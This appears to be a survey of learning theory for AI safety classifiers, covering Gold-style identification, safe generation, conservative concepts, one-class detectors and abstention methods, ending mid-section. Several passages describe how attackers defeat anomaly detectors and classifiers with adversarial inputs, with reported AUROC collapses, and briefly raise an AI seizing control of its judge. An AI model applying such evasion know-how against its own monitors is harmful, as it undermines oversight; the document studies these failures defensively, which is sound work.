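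The adversary starts by showing 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. If this went on forever, K would be A₀, so a successful learner has to guess A₀ at some point. When it does, the adversary shows −1 and then continues upwards. The examples now fit A₁, so the learner eventually has to guess A₁. The adversary then shows −2, and so on. If the learner ever fails to make the required guess, the adversary never shows another negative number, and the learner is wrong forever. If the learner always makes that guess, every integer eventually appears, so K is Z, and the learner has guessed something else infinitely many times. The argument holds however much computing power the learner has.

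### Angluin's condition

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which lists a learner can identify from allowed examples. Every candidate L on the list needs a tell-tale set, which is a finite set T of members of L such that no candidate containing T is a proper subset of L. Once the learner has seen T, it can guess L without the risk that K is a proper subset of L. According to *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026), this condition connects identification to machine teaching, the study of how a teacher can choose examples for a learner.

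Z has no tell-tale set in the game with Aₙ and Z. Any finite collection of whole numbers has a smallest member, and some Aₙ starts at or below it. That Aₙ contains the collection but not all of Z.

Other lists satisfy the condition even though allowed examples can never refute some of their candidates. Let Lᵢ be the positive multiples of i, so that L₁ is {1, 2, 3, …} and L₄ is {4, 8, 12, …}. Allowed examples never contradict L₁, because it contains every positive integer. A learner that keeps the first candidate on the list until an example contradicts it would therefore stay on L₁ forever. But {i} is a tell-tale set for Lᵢ, since the only other candidates that contain i are larger than Lᵢ. A learner that always guesses Lₘ, where m is the smallest number it has seen, will therefore eventually be right. When K is L₄, it is right as soon as 4 appears.

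Disallowed examples remove the need for any such condition. If the adversary has to show every string in the universe and label whether it belongs to K, a learner can identify K from any countable list of candidates, meaning a list whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, credit this result to Gold. The learner guesses the first candidate that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of K on the list differs from K on some string, and the learner discards it when that string appears. With Aₙ and Z, the label "disallowed" on −3 eliminates Z and every Aₙ from A₃ onwards, which no number of allowed examples could do.

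### Producing members without knowing where the set ends

Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's game but changed the learner's task. At each step the learner has to output a string that belongs to K and that the adversary hasn't shown yet. It generates from K in the limit if all its outputs are correct from some step on. They proved that a learner can do this for every countable list of infinite sets, using only allowed examples.

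In the game with Aₙ and Z, the learner can add 1 to the largest example so far. That number belongs to every candidate that fits the examples, so the learner doesn't need to identify which one is K.

For the general theorem, Kleinberg and Mullainathan have the learner consider the first t candidates at step t. They call a candidate critical if it contains all the examples so far and is a subset of every earlier candidate that also contains them. The learner picks the last critical candidate of the t and outputs a member it has not seen.

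Suppose K is L₄ in the list of multiples, and the first five examples are 12, 24, 36, 48 and 60. The candidates L₁ to L₄ all fit. L₂ is critical, because it is a subset of L₁. L₃ and L₄ are not, because 3 is not a multiple of 2 and 4 is not a multiple of 3. The learner therefore outputs 2, the lowest unseen member of L₂, which is not in K. If the next example is 8, L₃ no longer fits, so L₄ becomes critical and the learner outputs 4. No later candidate contains both 8 and 12, so the learner makes no more errors.

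The method works in general because K has a finite position on the list, so only finitely many candidates come before it. Each of these that lacks some member of K drops out when that member appears. Once all of these are gone, K is critical, and every critical candidate further down the list is a subset of K. The learner may never settle on K itself. If the list runs Z, A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, K is Z, and the examples are 0, 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on, the learner picks the Aₙ that starts at the smallest number seen so far. From the second step on, the set it picks is never K, but every string it outputs belongs to K.

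According to *Why Code, Why Now*, a generator only has to stay inside some infinite safe subset, whereas identification requires the complete boundary. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that their learner may end up drawing from an ever thinner part of K, and they see a trade-off between producing only valid strings and covering the full range of valid strings. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) also proved that generation remains possible for every countable list of languages when the adversary shows only an infinite part of K and can choose which part to hide.

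This is encouraging for generating allowed text, but it helps little with building a safety classifier. A generator can keep to a small part of the allowed set, whereas a classifier has to judge whatever a user sends. In the last example, a classifier that admitted only the learner's current Aₙ would block every number below the smallest one seen, although all of them are allowed. Some methods deliberately accept such errors and draw the boundary tightly around the approved examples, while others abstain on unfamiliar inputs. The theorem also gives a reason to doubt that a good generative model of the allowed set must contain a good description of where that set ends, since a model can produce allowed strings indefinitely without one.

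### Checking whether a generator leaves the set

Checking someone else's generator is a task that falls between identifying a set and producing its members. Let G be the set of all outputs that a language model can produce. A detector receives examples of K, as before, and can query whether any particular string is in G. It must decide whether G lies entirely inside K, and its answers must be correct from some step on. Theorists have studied this as a model of hallucination detection, with K as the set of true statements. If K is instead the set of allowed outputs, the detector must decide whether the model can ever produce a disallowed one.

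Detection from allowed examples alone is possible for a list of candidates exactly when identification is. It is straightforward to prove that identification makes detection possible. At step t, a learner that can identify K compares G with its current guess on the first t strings of the universe, and raises an alarm if it finds a string that is in G but not in the guess. Once the guess is permanently correct, the alarm is too, except that it may be delayed until the search reaches a string in G that is outside K.

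The other half builds an identifier out of a detector. The learner runs the detector on each candidate as though that candidate were the output of a language model. The examples rule out any candidate that lacks some member of K. The detector raises an alarm for any candidate that extends beyond K, which allowed examples can't rule out. Eventually, the first candidate on the list to pass both tests is K. A detector that worked from allowed examples on every countable list would therefore contradict Gold's theorem.

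If the detector receives every string in the universe with its label, the task becomes possible for every countable list. The detector stores each string labelled "disallowed" and raises an alarm if one of them is in G. If G contains a string outside K, such a string eventually appears among the labelled examples and triggers the alarm. If G stays inside K, no such string exists, so the detector never raises an alarm.

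In the multiples example, if K is the multiples of 4 and G is the multiples of 2, the label "disallowed" on 2 immediately shows that G contains a number outside K. Allowed examples also suffice here, because the list is identifiable, but they never prove that 2 is disallowed. The detector can guess that K is the multiples of the smallest number seen so far. That number is always at least 4, so the guessed set excludes 2 and the detector raises an alarm. But L₁ and L₂ still fit all the examples, and if 2 ever appeared, the detector would have to withdraw the alarm. If the candidates are Aₙ and Z, and G is Z, no detector can succeed from allowed examples, because the adversary can add a new negative number each time the detector raises an alarm, just as it did after each guess in Gold's game.

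The positive result is limited because the detector with labels doesn't generalise. It memorises disallowed strings, and its guarantee depends entirely on every string appearing with a label. Gold's labelled learner does generalise to unseen strings, but only because it is given a list of candidates that contains K. A neural network trained on a finite sample of both kinds of example has neither advantage. For such a network, disallowed examples can still eliminate boundaries that lie too far out, which allowed examples alone can't do.

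### Harmful examples without confirmed safe ones

Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026), in *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, obtained a result that at first seems to conflict with this. Their learner sees strings from a target language K, labelled 1, and strings from a harmful language H, labelled 0. The allowed set is K∖H, the strings in K that are not in H. A string in both K and H may appear with the label 1 early on and with the label 0 much later.

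They proved that, even with examples of harm, no learner can identify the allowed set for every choice of K and H. Their proof again uses whole numbers. In the game they construct, K is the set of all whole numbers. The learner can tell this from the first example, which is a number that no other candidate for K contains. H always includes 0 and the positive even numbers. It may also include the negative numbers from −1 down to some −a, or all the negative numbers. So the positive odd numbers are allowed, and the learner only has to work out which negative numbers are also allowed.

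The adversary first shows harmful examples that are all even and not negative. The learner must eventually guess that every negative number is allowed, because that would be correct if nothing else were harmful. The adversary then labels −1 as harmful, waits until the learner guesses that everything below −1 is allowed, labels −2 as harmful, and so on. If the learner ever fails to make the next such guess, the adversary stops adding harmful numbers and the learner stays wrong. Otherwise every negative number is harmful, only the positive odd numbers are allowed, and the learner has been wrong infinitely many times.

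Anastasopoulos and colleagues explain the failure by pointing out that the learner may see only some of the disallowed strings. A string outside both K and H is disallowed but appears in neither set of examples. This gap exists in general, but it can't explain the failure in their own construction. There K contains every whole number, so H contains every disallowed number, and the adversary eventually shows them all.

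The learner has no confirmation that anything is allowed. The label 1 on −5 means only that −5 belongs to K, and −5 may still be labelled 0 later. Since the learner already knows K, it only has to learn H, but it must do so from members of H alone. This is Gold's original problem with harmful examples in place of allowed ones. The possible versions of H grow by one number at a time, and their union is also a candidate, just as Z was for A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on.

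This does not conflict with the earlier result, because the labels mean different things in the two settings. In the fully labelled game, each label is final. If −5 is labelled allowed, the learner can eliminate every version of H that contains −5, and it soon has no wrong candidates left. Examples of K and H do not let the learner eliminate candidates in this way.

Logs of ordinary chatbot traffic are closer to examples of K than to confirmed allowed examples, because an unflagged request may be allowed or may not have been reviewed. Developers of deployed classifiers train on examples from both sides of the boundary, and this result suggests that it matters how they obtained the allowed ones.

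### When safe generation is possible

Generation also loses its advantage in this setting. Anastasopoulos and colleagues require a safe generator to output new members of K∖H if there are infinitely many, and a stop symbol if there are only finitely many or none. They prove that for some pairs of lists, every generator fails to meet this requirement.

The sets Aₙ and Z also show this when they are the candidates for H and K is known to be Z. If H is A₀, the generator eventually has to output negative numbers. The adversary waits until it does, then adds −1 to the harmful examples and waits for a number below −1, and so on. In the end every integer is harmful, so the generator should have settled on the stop symbol, but it kept producing numbers. This example depends on the requirement to stop. A generator free to output anything when nothing is allowed could always pick a number below every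 number it has seen, and would eventually be right whenever allowed numbers exist.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues also argue that safe generation is at least as hard as identification in general. A learner could test whether one candidate lies inside another by treating the first as K and the second as H, because a safe generator would then output the stop symbol. The learner could then sort the candidates that fit its examples and guess the smallest. This argument has a gap because it assumes that after some finite time no proper subset of K still fits the examples. If K is Z and the other candidates are A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, some Aₙ always fits, and the learner would keep guessing one of these sets instead of Z. Identification is impossible here even though comparing the sets is trivial. The impossibility of safe generation doesn't depend on this argument, since they prove it separately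 for generators that can look up whether any difference between two sets is empty.

Other assumptions make safe generation possible. The most general one given is that every candidate for K has infinitely many members outside every candidate for H. The generator can then be cautious about both sets by taking a small set that fits the examples of K and removing a large set that fits the examples of H. Eventually, whatever remains lies within K∖H, and the assumption guarantees that something always remains. Without it, this method can leave nothing, even though allowed strings exist.

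The problem is also tractable when K and H overlap in only finitely many strings, even if H is infinite. Every string in the overlap eventually appears among the examples, so a generator that outputs only unseen members of K eventually avoids all of them. A third tractable case is when the learner can identify both K and H and can also determine whether the difference between two sets is empty. Neither ability is enough alone. Even with complete descriptions of both sets, deciding whether K∖H is empty can be as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary computer program ever halts.

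Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude informally from this that narrow definitions of harm are achievable, while a very broad one can make the task intractable because it might cover all of K. The size of the harmful set is still a poor guide to the difficulty of the task, since a rule against strings that contain a particular word is easy to follow even though it excludes infinitely many strings.

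### Pairs that lie on opposite sides

Another way to teach a boundary is to show pairs of items that it separates. Gardner and colleagues did this with their edited test items, but they also supplied the correct answers. Li and colleagues studied what a learner can do without those answers. In their game, each observation is a pair of items, exactly one of which is allowed, and the learner is never told which. Every allowed item has to appear in some pair, but some disallowed items may never appear.

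Unlabelled pairs of one allowed and one disallowed example contain information about where the boundary runs but almost none about which side is allowed. If the list of candidates includes both a set and its complement, every pair that fits one also fits the other, so no learner can tell them apart. Learning can be impossible even when the list contains no complements. Suppose the allowed set is either {a₁, a₂, a₃, …} or {b₁, b₂, b₃, …}, with no members in common. One example known to be allowed would identify the correct set, but the adversary can show the pairs {a₁, b₁}, {a₂, b₂} and so on forever, all of which fit both candidates.

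Li and colleagues worked out exactly when identification from correct pairs is possible. Angluin's condition must still hold, and whenever neither of two candidates contains the other, the two must together cover the entire universe and share at least one member. This is a severe requirement for a safety rule, because two rival versions would normally agree that at least one input is disallowed, and so wouldn't cover the universe between them. Unless one version were strictly more permissive than the other, an adversary could choose pairs that fit both. With correct data, then, these pairs are strictly less useful for identification than allowed examples.

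The comparison changes if some of the data are wrong. Suppose every item is allowed except one, s, which the learner has to find. If a single allowed example may be wrong, the adversary can show every item as allowed, which fits every possible choice of s. With pairs, every correct observation contains s, the only disallowed item. The learner counts how many pairs each item is missing from. Only incorrect pairs add to the count for s, while the count for any other item keeps growing, so s eventually has the lowest count. This works for any finite number of incorrect pairs, even if the learner doesn't know the number in advance.

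Li and colleagues found that, for every fixed number of errors from one upwards, a learner can identify some lists from pairs but not from allowed examples, while the reverse is true of other lists. If the number of errors can grow without limit, however slowly, a learner can no longer use pairs to distinguish any two candidates. A developer who knows which item in each pair is disallowed has more information than this theory assumes, because each pair then supplies one confirmed allowed example and one disallowed example.

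### Asking instead of waiting

The learner in all these games has to wait for whatever the adversary shows. If it could choose any string and ask whether it was allowed, it could go through the universe in order and label every string itself. Gold's positive result would then apply to every countable list. In the opening example, asking about one string of odd length would settle whether the allowed set is all strings or only those of even length.

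When training a generator, the obvious items to ask about are its own outputs. *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kalai and colleagues, 2018) studies a learner that receives random valid examples and can also ask whether an item of its choice is invalid. The learner's goal is to produce a model that fits the valid examples well and almost never generates anything invalid. It may need exponentially many questions if it has to return a model from a given class, but a polynomial number is enough if it may return one from outside the class.

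This guarantee is more practical than Gold's because it concerns a finite number of questions and tolerates a small rate of invalid outputs. It also focuses labelling on what the model actually produces. But it applies to a generator that rarely produces invalid outputs, whereas a classifier receives inputs that other people choose, and an attacker has reason to choose ones that the model would rarely generate.

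### Unlimited data and no attacker

Identification and generation in the limit describe what happens with unlimited examples, so a guarantee of eventual success may be useless in practice. *Language Generation* (2025) makes this objection to Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem and studies how many examples a generator needs when the list of candidates is finite. According to a summary by Anastasopoulos and colleagues, it finds that even simple classes of formal languages may require more examples than any computable bound.

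The games also assume that the true set is on a list the learner knows in advance, and that the learner can check any string against any candidate on it. A rule against helping with fraud comes with no such list. This weakens the positive results, including the one for fully labelled data, but has little effect on the negative results, because a learner that knows less can't do better.

The adversary in these games chooses the training examples and their order, but doesn't alter inputs at test time. The games also have no measure of distance between strings, so there is no margin and no notion of a small change to a string. An attacker would find no errors in a learner that has identified K, but any other learner may be wrong about a single string or infinitely many. The theory doesn't predict whether those strings are close to ordinary requests or far from anything a user would send.

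## Drawing the boundary tightly around approved examples, or abstaining

When a learner's examples fit several possible allowed sets, some inputs may belong to only some of those sets. The learner can treat all such inputs as disallowed, or it can abstain and leave the decision to someone else. Both options keep it from accepting disallowed inputs, but also from accepting some allowed ones.

### Rules that are simple and narrow

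Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on a website about AI alignment, proposes choosing a simple rule that admits as little as possible. Suppose someone tells a learner that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are in a set, while 4, 14 and 28 are not. The rule "all odd numbers" fits these labels, but it also admits −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, which have little in common with the examples except being odd. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" is almost as simple and admits only nine numbers. "All prime numbers between 3 and 19" is slightly more complicated and admits seven. A list of the four examples is the narrowest rule, but it isn't simple, and it would block every number the learner hasn't seen.

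The seven labels don't determine which rule is right. The narrow rules wrongly block infinitely many numbers if the intended set is all odd numbers, while the simple rule wrongly admits infinitely many if the intended set is the primes up to 19. A conservative learner assumes that wrongly admitting a number is the worse mistake.

The article is mainly about AI systems that make things, and its main example is the burrito problem. An AI sees five burritos and five other objects, and then has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. Its rule must permit a burrito that differs from those five but exclude one that contains botulinum toxin. A learner trained only to find the simplest boundary has no basis for excluding poison unless a poisoned burrito appears among the disallowed examples. Even then it might learn to avoid only that poison and still accept burritos with ricin or radioactive iodine,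 so developers would have to think of every danger in advance. With a narrow rule, they would have to anticipate fewer dangers, because the absence of poison from the five allowed burritos is itself evidence about what belongs in one.

Arbital adds that the rule should apply to burritos, not pictures of them, since a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one. Similarly, a chatbot's input classifier has only the text of a request for help with a locked car, so no rule, however narrow, lets it determine whose car it is.

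### Why a heavier penalty is not enough

In the comments on the article, a reader asked whether a conservative concept is simply a classifier designed to wrongly admit as few examples as possible. Another comment proposed a training loss that weights wrongly admitted examples 100 times as heavily as wrongly blocked ones and also penalises complexity.

A heavier penalty for wrongly admitted examples is not enough, because it affects only the disallowed examples that developers have collected. In the number example, "all odd numbers" already blocks 4, 14 and 28, so its penalty is zero whatever the weight. In the earlier example with two normal distributions, a stricter threshold blocked more borderline inputs but still admitted the strange input at −12. As a reply on Arbital points out, training data may be ambiguous in ways that nobody has noticed.

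Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) listed conservative concepts among eight open research problems in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They imagine a system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and now has to make screwdrivers. Extremely tiny ones may be cheaper to make, and the simplest description of a screwdriver may well include them. But a rule that allowed only exact copies of the 10,000 examples would be too narrow, because the system couldn't copy any of them exactly and would conclude that it can't make a screwdriver.

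Taylor and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the choice of disallowed examples. These need to resemble the disallowed objects that the classifier will meet in use, but a system that searches for high-scoring objects produces edge cases that the training set lacks. Developers can add such cases, but people may find weird objects hard to label, and the retrained models still have adversarial examples. Another option is to compare objects only on a few important features. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, could extract these features, but Taylor and colleagues warn that it may have adversarial examples too. They also doubt whether "conservative concepts" are a natural category, because many rules lie between the simplest and the narrowest, and it isn't clear what would make one of them the reasonable choice.

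### What the learner is supposed to generalise

In *It seems critical to distin...*, a comment on Arbital, the alignment researcher Christiano (2016) asked what the AI is meant to learn from the burritos. It might have to extend the concept "burrito" to new objects in the way people intend. Or a burrito might be whatever a procedure that people can actually run would accept, given enough time, in which case the AI only has to avoid mistakes about the procedure's verdict. Christiano said he felt hopeless about extending the intended concept. If there is a procedure, he saw no need to build in conservatism, because an AI that can recognise definite burritos could earn a high reward by making only those, so ordinary training would already favour caution.

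Yudkowsky asked in reply whether this assumed a flawless judge, one that the AI couldn't seize control of and that knew about every poison. Christiano thought the judge probably needs to be only modestly more powerful than the AI. A judge that checks 1% of the burritos can spend 50 times the AI's resources on each one.

For a safety classifier, the procedure that determines the correct label could be review by a panel with plenty of time. The panel could then label a request unlike any training example, and the classifier would need to detect when to refer a request to it. This favours abstaining on unfamiliar requests over blocking them all. However, abstaining doesn't protect against dangers that the panel would miss, and panel review is too slow for a user waiting for an answer.

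In *To me, the most natural way* (2016), Christiano also suggested that the AI could keep many hypotheses about what a burrito is and make the object that is most probably one. Yudkowsky answered that this could still lead to extremes. If the disallowed examples are stale burritos, the AI might raise the probability by removing every trace of staleness, and make something unlike any burrito it has seen. The classifier for the two normal distributions has the same problem, since its log-odds of −4x keep rising as x falls below all the allowed examples. The AI avoids this only if at least one of its hypotheses is that a burrito can be too fresh.

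### Penalising volume

In *Open-Category Classification*, Alex Turner proposed building conservatism into the training loss. Open-category classification is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes in the training set. Turner's loss adds up the errors on the training examples, a penalty for complexity, and a penalty for the share of the input space that the classifier assigns to any known class. The classifier labels everything else "unknown". The complexity penalty stops it from drawing a contorted boundary around individual examples, and the volume penalty stops it from assigning half of the space to each class. The classifier may exclude an approved example that lies far from the rest to keep the volume small. As similar examples accumulate, their errors eventually outweigh the penalty and the region expands to include them.

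A commenter on the proposal considered multiplying the errors by the volume but concluded that the two have to be added. If they were multiplied, a classifier that calls everything unknown would have a volume of zero and therefore a perfect total loss of zero.

Measuring the volume is hard for neural networks. A decision tree splits the input space by explicit conditions, so one can count exactly how many inputs reach each leaf. Neural networks don't provide such conditions, and estimating the volume by sampling is impractical because random images would almost never be classified as, for example, "cat". Turner's most promising idea was to measure the volume in an autoencoder's compressed representation, but he reported no experiments.

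Volume is also awkward to use in a loss. A region that leaves each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit half its range fills only 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the space, or about 10⁻²³⁶. Turner recognised that the raw share would be negligible in the loss, so some function has to rescale it. For text, volume would presumably mean the number of strings the classifier admits. Nearly all strings of a given length are gibberish, so a classifier could score very well by blocking gibberish, regardless of which readable requests it let through.

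### Support vector data description

An older method avoids the measurement problem by fixing the shape of the region. Tax and Duin (1999), in *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors*, fitted the smallest possible sphere around a set of examples. Their method, support vector data description or SVDD, needs only allowed examples. Chang, Lee and Lin give its objective as

min over R, a and ξ of R² + C Σ ξᵢ

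subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every example xᵢ

Here a is the centre of the sphere and R its radius. The function φ turns an input into a list of features, and the sphere lies in the space of those features. The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which example i's squared distance from the centre exceeds R², and is zero for examples inside the sphere. The constant C controls the penalty for leaving examples outside the sphere. SVDD treats a new input x as an outlier if ‖φ(x) − a‖² > R².

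Suppose the allowed numbers are Arbital's 3, 5, 13 and 19, and φ(x) = x. If C is 0.5 or more, the sphere is the interval from 3 to 19, with centre 11 and radius 8. With C = 0.4, leaving two examples outside lowers the objective, because reducing R² by 1 adds only 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 in slack penalties. The best interval runs from 5 to 14.6, and the objective falls from 64 to about 57. The volume penalty has tightened the boundary, but the method now blocks 3 and 19, which the rule-maker expressly approved.

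Both intervals also contain 14, and the wider one contains 4, since SVDD in this form uses no disallowed examples. Suppose φ has a second feature that is 0 for odd numbers and 10 for even ones. With C = 0.5, the radius is still 8, and every even number is at least 10 away from the centre. The method now admits exactly the odd numbers from 3 to 19, which is one of Arbital's conservative rules. But a boundary is tight only relative to the chosen features, and SVDD doesn't choose them, so somebody had to know that parity mattered in order to include it.

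### Attacks on one-class detectors

Arbital acknowledges that strong optimisation might find a loophole in whatever "conservative" turns out to mean. For a safety classifier, the attacker supplies that optimisation. Attackers now rarely face SVDD with fixed features, because newer detectors such as Deep SVDD train a neural network to compute the features φ. The sphere may be small in feature space, but a small change to an image can move its features a long way, for the same reasons that it can change an ordinary classifier's score.

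In the usual test, the detector trains on images from one class, and images from the other classes count as outliers. Researchers score it by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random outlier as more unusual than a random image from the training class. Guessing gives 50%, and a score near 0% means the attack has reversed the ranking almost completely.

*Anomaly Detection using One-Class Neural Networks* (2018) tested several detectors on the related task of recognising adversarially altered stop signs as unusual. SVDD scored 52.5%, and two versions of Deep SVDD scored about 67%. Attacks on the detector itself are much more damaging. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) used an autoencoder trained on a single digit, assuming it would reconstruct other digits badly. Its average AUROC fell from 96.4% on unaltered images to 5.1% under projected gradient descent attacks.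 Ordinary adversarial training raised the score under attack to 35.7%, and the paper's own defence, PrincipaLS, raised it to 70.6%.

*Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) compared ten detectors under AutoAttack. The table gives AUROC in percent for six of them. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Detector | Designed to resist attacks | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | SVHN |
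|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | no | 16.6 | 15.4 | 4.3 |
| PANDA | no | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| PatchCore | no | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| APAE | yes | 2.0 | 28.6 | 0.3 |
| OCSDF | yes | 26.9 | 66.2 | 6.1 |
| PrincipaLS | yes | 29.6 | 77.3 | 8.9 |

All six do far worse than random guessing on both sets of colour photographs. When a neural network computes the features, a boundary around the allowed examples is evidently no harder to cross than a boundary between two classes.

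*RODEO* (2025) reports much better results for a detector trained both against attacks and on artificial outliers. Its average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 87.4% on unaltered images and 69.3% under AutoAttack, though the score under attack was only 53.6% for the hardest class. The comparison with the table is rough because the figures come from different papers. Still, the improvement came with training on examples from outside the allowed class, which a purely one-class method does not use.

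### Abstaining on a batch of inputs

Taylor and colleagues retell a story about a network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network learned to classify the photographs by brightness. They wanted a learner that would detect the missing combinations and request labels for them. In the "Knows What It Knows" framework, a learner keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible and answers only when all of them agree. If it were given a photograph of an American tank in sunshine, it would request the label from a person and then discard the hypotheses that got it wrong. The framework limits the number of requests, but researchers know efficient algorithms only for simple kinds of hypothesis.

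Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved a guarantee for abstention that holds whatever inputs the attacker sends. It requires no measure of distance, which makes it attractive for text, but it assumes that the true rule f belongs to a known class of rules with a finite VC dimension d. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that rules from the class can label in every possible combination. For intervals on a line it is 2, since no interval can include two points and leave out a third between them.

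The learner starts with n correctly labelled examples drawn from a distribution P and picks from the class a rule h that fits them all. Then n new inputs arrive, also drawn from P, and the attacker may replace any number of them after looking at h, f and the learner's program. The learner receives the whole unlabelled batch before deciding where to abstain.

The algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

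1. Look for another rule c in the class that gives the same answers as h on every training example but disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the batch. Inputs that the algorithm has already rejected don't count as disagreements.
2. If there is such a rule, reject every input on which c and h disagree, and go back to step 1.
3. If there is none, stop, and use h for all the inputs that remain.

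Each round rejects more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. When the algorithm stops, h is wrong on at most a share ε of the batch. If h were wrong on more, the true rule f would qualify as c, because f fits all the training examples. Rejectron never rejects a training example, since every c agrees with h on all of them. Ordinary inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, so Rejectron is unlikely to reject many of them.

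With probability at least 1 − δ, the errors on the batch and the rejections among the n original inputs are both at most a share

ε* = √((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

For intervals, with n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 2.7%. For d = 1,000 it gives 59%, and reaching 2.7% would take about 75 million examples. Large neural networks can have a VC dimension in the millions or more, so the formula gives no useful guarantee for them at ordinary sample sizes. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that for some classes no algorithm can improve on the √(d/n) rate by more than logarithmic factors.

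An attacker who finds one input that a classifier gets wrong can send it repeatedly, so it helps to examine inputs as a batch. In an experiment with eight handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues took one misread image of each letter and made 3,000 copies, each with a single pixel slightly changed. SelectiveNet, a network that learns from training data alone when to abstain, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 76.78% on the adversarial test. A simplified relative of Rejectron kept both errors and unnecessary rejections low. It trains a second classifier to tell the new inputs from the training examples, which works here because thousands of near-identical images stand out as a group even if each looks normal by itself.

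### Abstaining on one input at a time

Gluch and colleagues sketch a version of the defence for systems such as chatbots, which have to respond to each request as it comes. Given a new input, the learner searches for two rules that agree on all the training examples but disagree on that input, and abstains if it finds them. If it answers, the answer is correct, because the true rule is among those that agree.

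Their argument that the learner rarely abstains has a gap. It relies on the fact that any two rules that agree on the training examples also agree on almost all ordinary inputs. But the learner may use a different pair of rules for each input, and different pairs can disagree in different places, so it could still abstain often.

Intervals provide a counterexample. Suppose that the allowed set is a very short interval and that every training example falls outside it. For any new number x, a tiny interval around x that contains no training example fits all the labels, and so does a similar interval that excludes x. The two disagree on x, so the learner abstains on every new input, however many disallowed examples it has. Yet any two intervals that fit the labels disagree only inside one or two of the gaps between neighbouring examples.

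One allowed example in the training set fixes this for intervals. Every interval that fits the training data must then contain that example, so the candidates can disagree only in the gaps between the outermost allowed examples and their nearest disallowed neighbours. The difficulty remains in other classes. Goldwasser and colleagues cite Jyrki Kivinen's 1990 proof that a learner that must never make an error, and can abstain only rarely, needs exponentially many examples to learn rectangles, even without an attacker.

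Rejectron avoids the problem because it doesn't act on small disagreements. It rejects a region only if more than a share ε of the batch falls there, so a bad input gets through if few others fall in the same region. At 2.7% of 100,000 inputs, the guarantee allows up to 2,700 errors. That may be acceptable for a spam filter, since spammers need many messages to get through, but it is much less useful against someone who needs only one dangerous answer.

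### The cost to unusual but allowed inputs

The guarantee of few rejections covers only inputs that resemble the training data. For new traffic with a different distribution Q, Goldwasser and colleagues bound the share of rejections by the share under the training distribution P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference in the probability that P and Q assign to any set of inputs. If a chatbot becomes popular in a new profession and 30% of its requests are now unlike anything in the training set, the classifier could reject all of those requests without violating the guarantee.

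In one such case from the experiment with letters, half of the test set consisted of capitals, although the training set was all lower case. A capital A counted as the same letter as a small a, so every image had a correct answer, but SelectiveNet rejected 45.89% of the set, almost exclusively capitals. Its error rate on the rest was only 0.81%. Someone who regards capitals as suspicious would call this a success, but people who write in capitals would have most of their valid letters rejected.

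Disagreement about the rule itself also makes errors and rejections harder to avoid. If the best rule in the class still mislabels a share η of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that both errors and rejections stay below √(η/8), which is about 3.5% when η = 1%. Human reviewers often disagree about borderline requests, so a safety classifier is likely to face a larger η than a handwriting classifier.

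These rejections may also affect some groups more than others. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method where the training data represent some groups poorly, and mention commercial systems that were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces. They recommend collecting more varied examples, even at greater expense. A chatbot classifier that abstains or has a narrow boundary would be most likely to reject messages from people who write in a dialect or language that its developers hardly sampled.

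## Using probability under a generative model to test membership

A generative model trained on allowed examples offers another way to recognise unfamiliar inputs. It estimates how densely allowed inputs fall around each point. The simplest membership test admits an input x if

log p(x) ≥ τ

Here p(x) is the density the model gives to x, usually called the likelihood of x, and τ is a threshold. The model learned only from allowed examples, so p(x) stands for p(x | allowed).

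### Setting the threshold

Developers can set τ by choosing the share α of allowed inputs that they are willing to block. They compute log p(x) for allowed examples that the model did not train on, and place τ so that a share α of the values falls below it. With 10,000 examples and α = 1%, τ goes just above the 100 lowest values. The two-deviation rule for the two normal distributions is one such test, with τ at about −2.9 and α at 4.6%.

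*The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) uses a standard inequality to bound the sampling error in such a calibration. With 10,000 examples, there is a 95% probability that the true share of wrongly blocked inputs is within 1.4 percentage points of the measured share, so a measured 1% could be a true 2.4%. The bound holds even if the model is poor, because the calibration uses the model's own scores. However, a poor model lets through more disallowed inputs, and bounding that error requires assumptions about what disallowed inputs are like.

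Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that infinitely many regions contain 95% of a distribution. A density threshold selects the one with the smallest volume, which Turner's volume penalty also favours. The threshold therefore blocks the rarest allowed inputs, and it stops disallowed inputs only if they fall where allowed ones are sparse.

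### House numbers under a model of photographs

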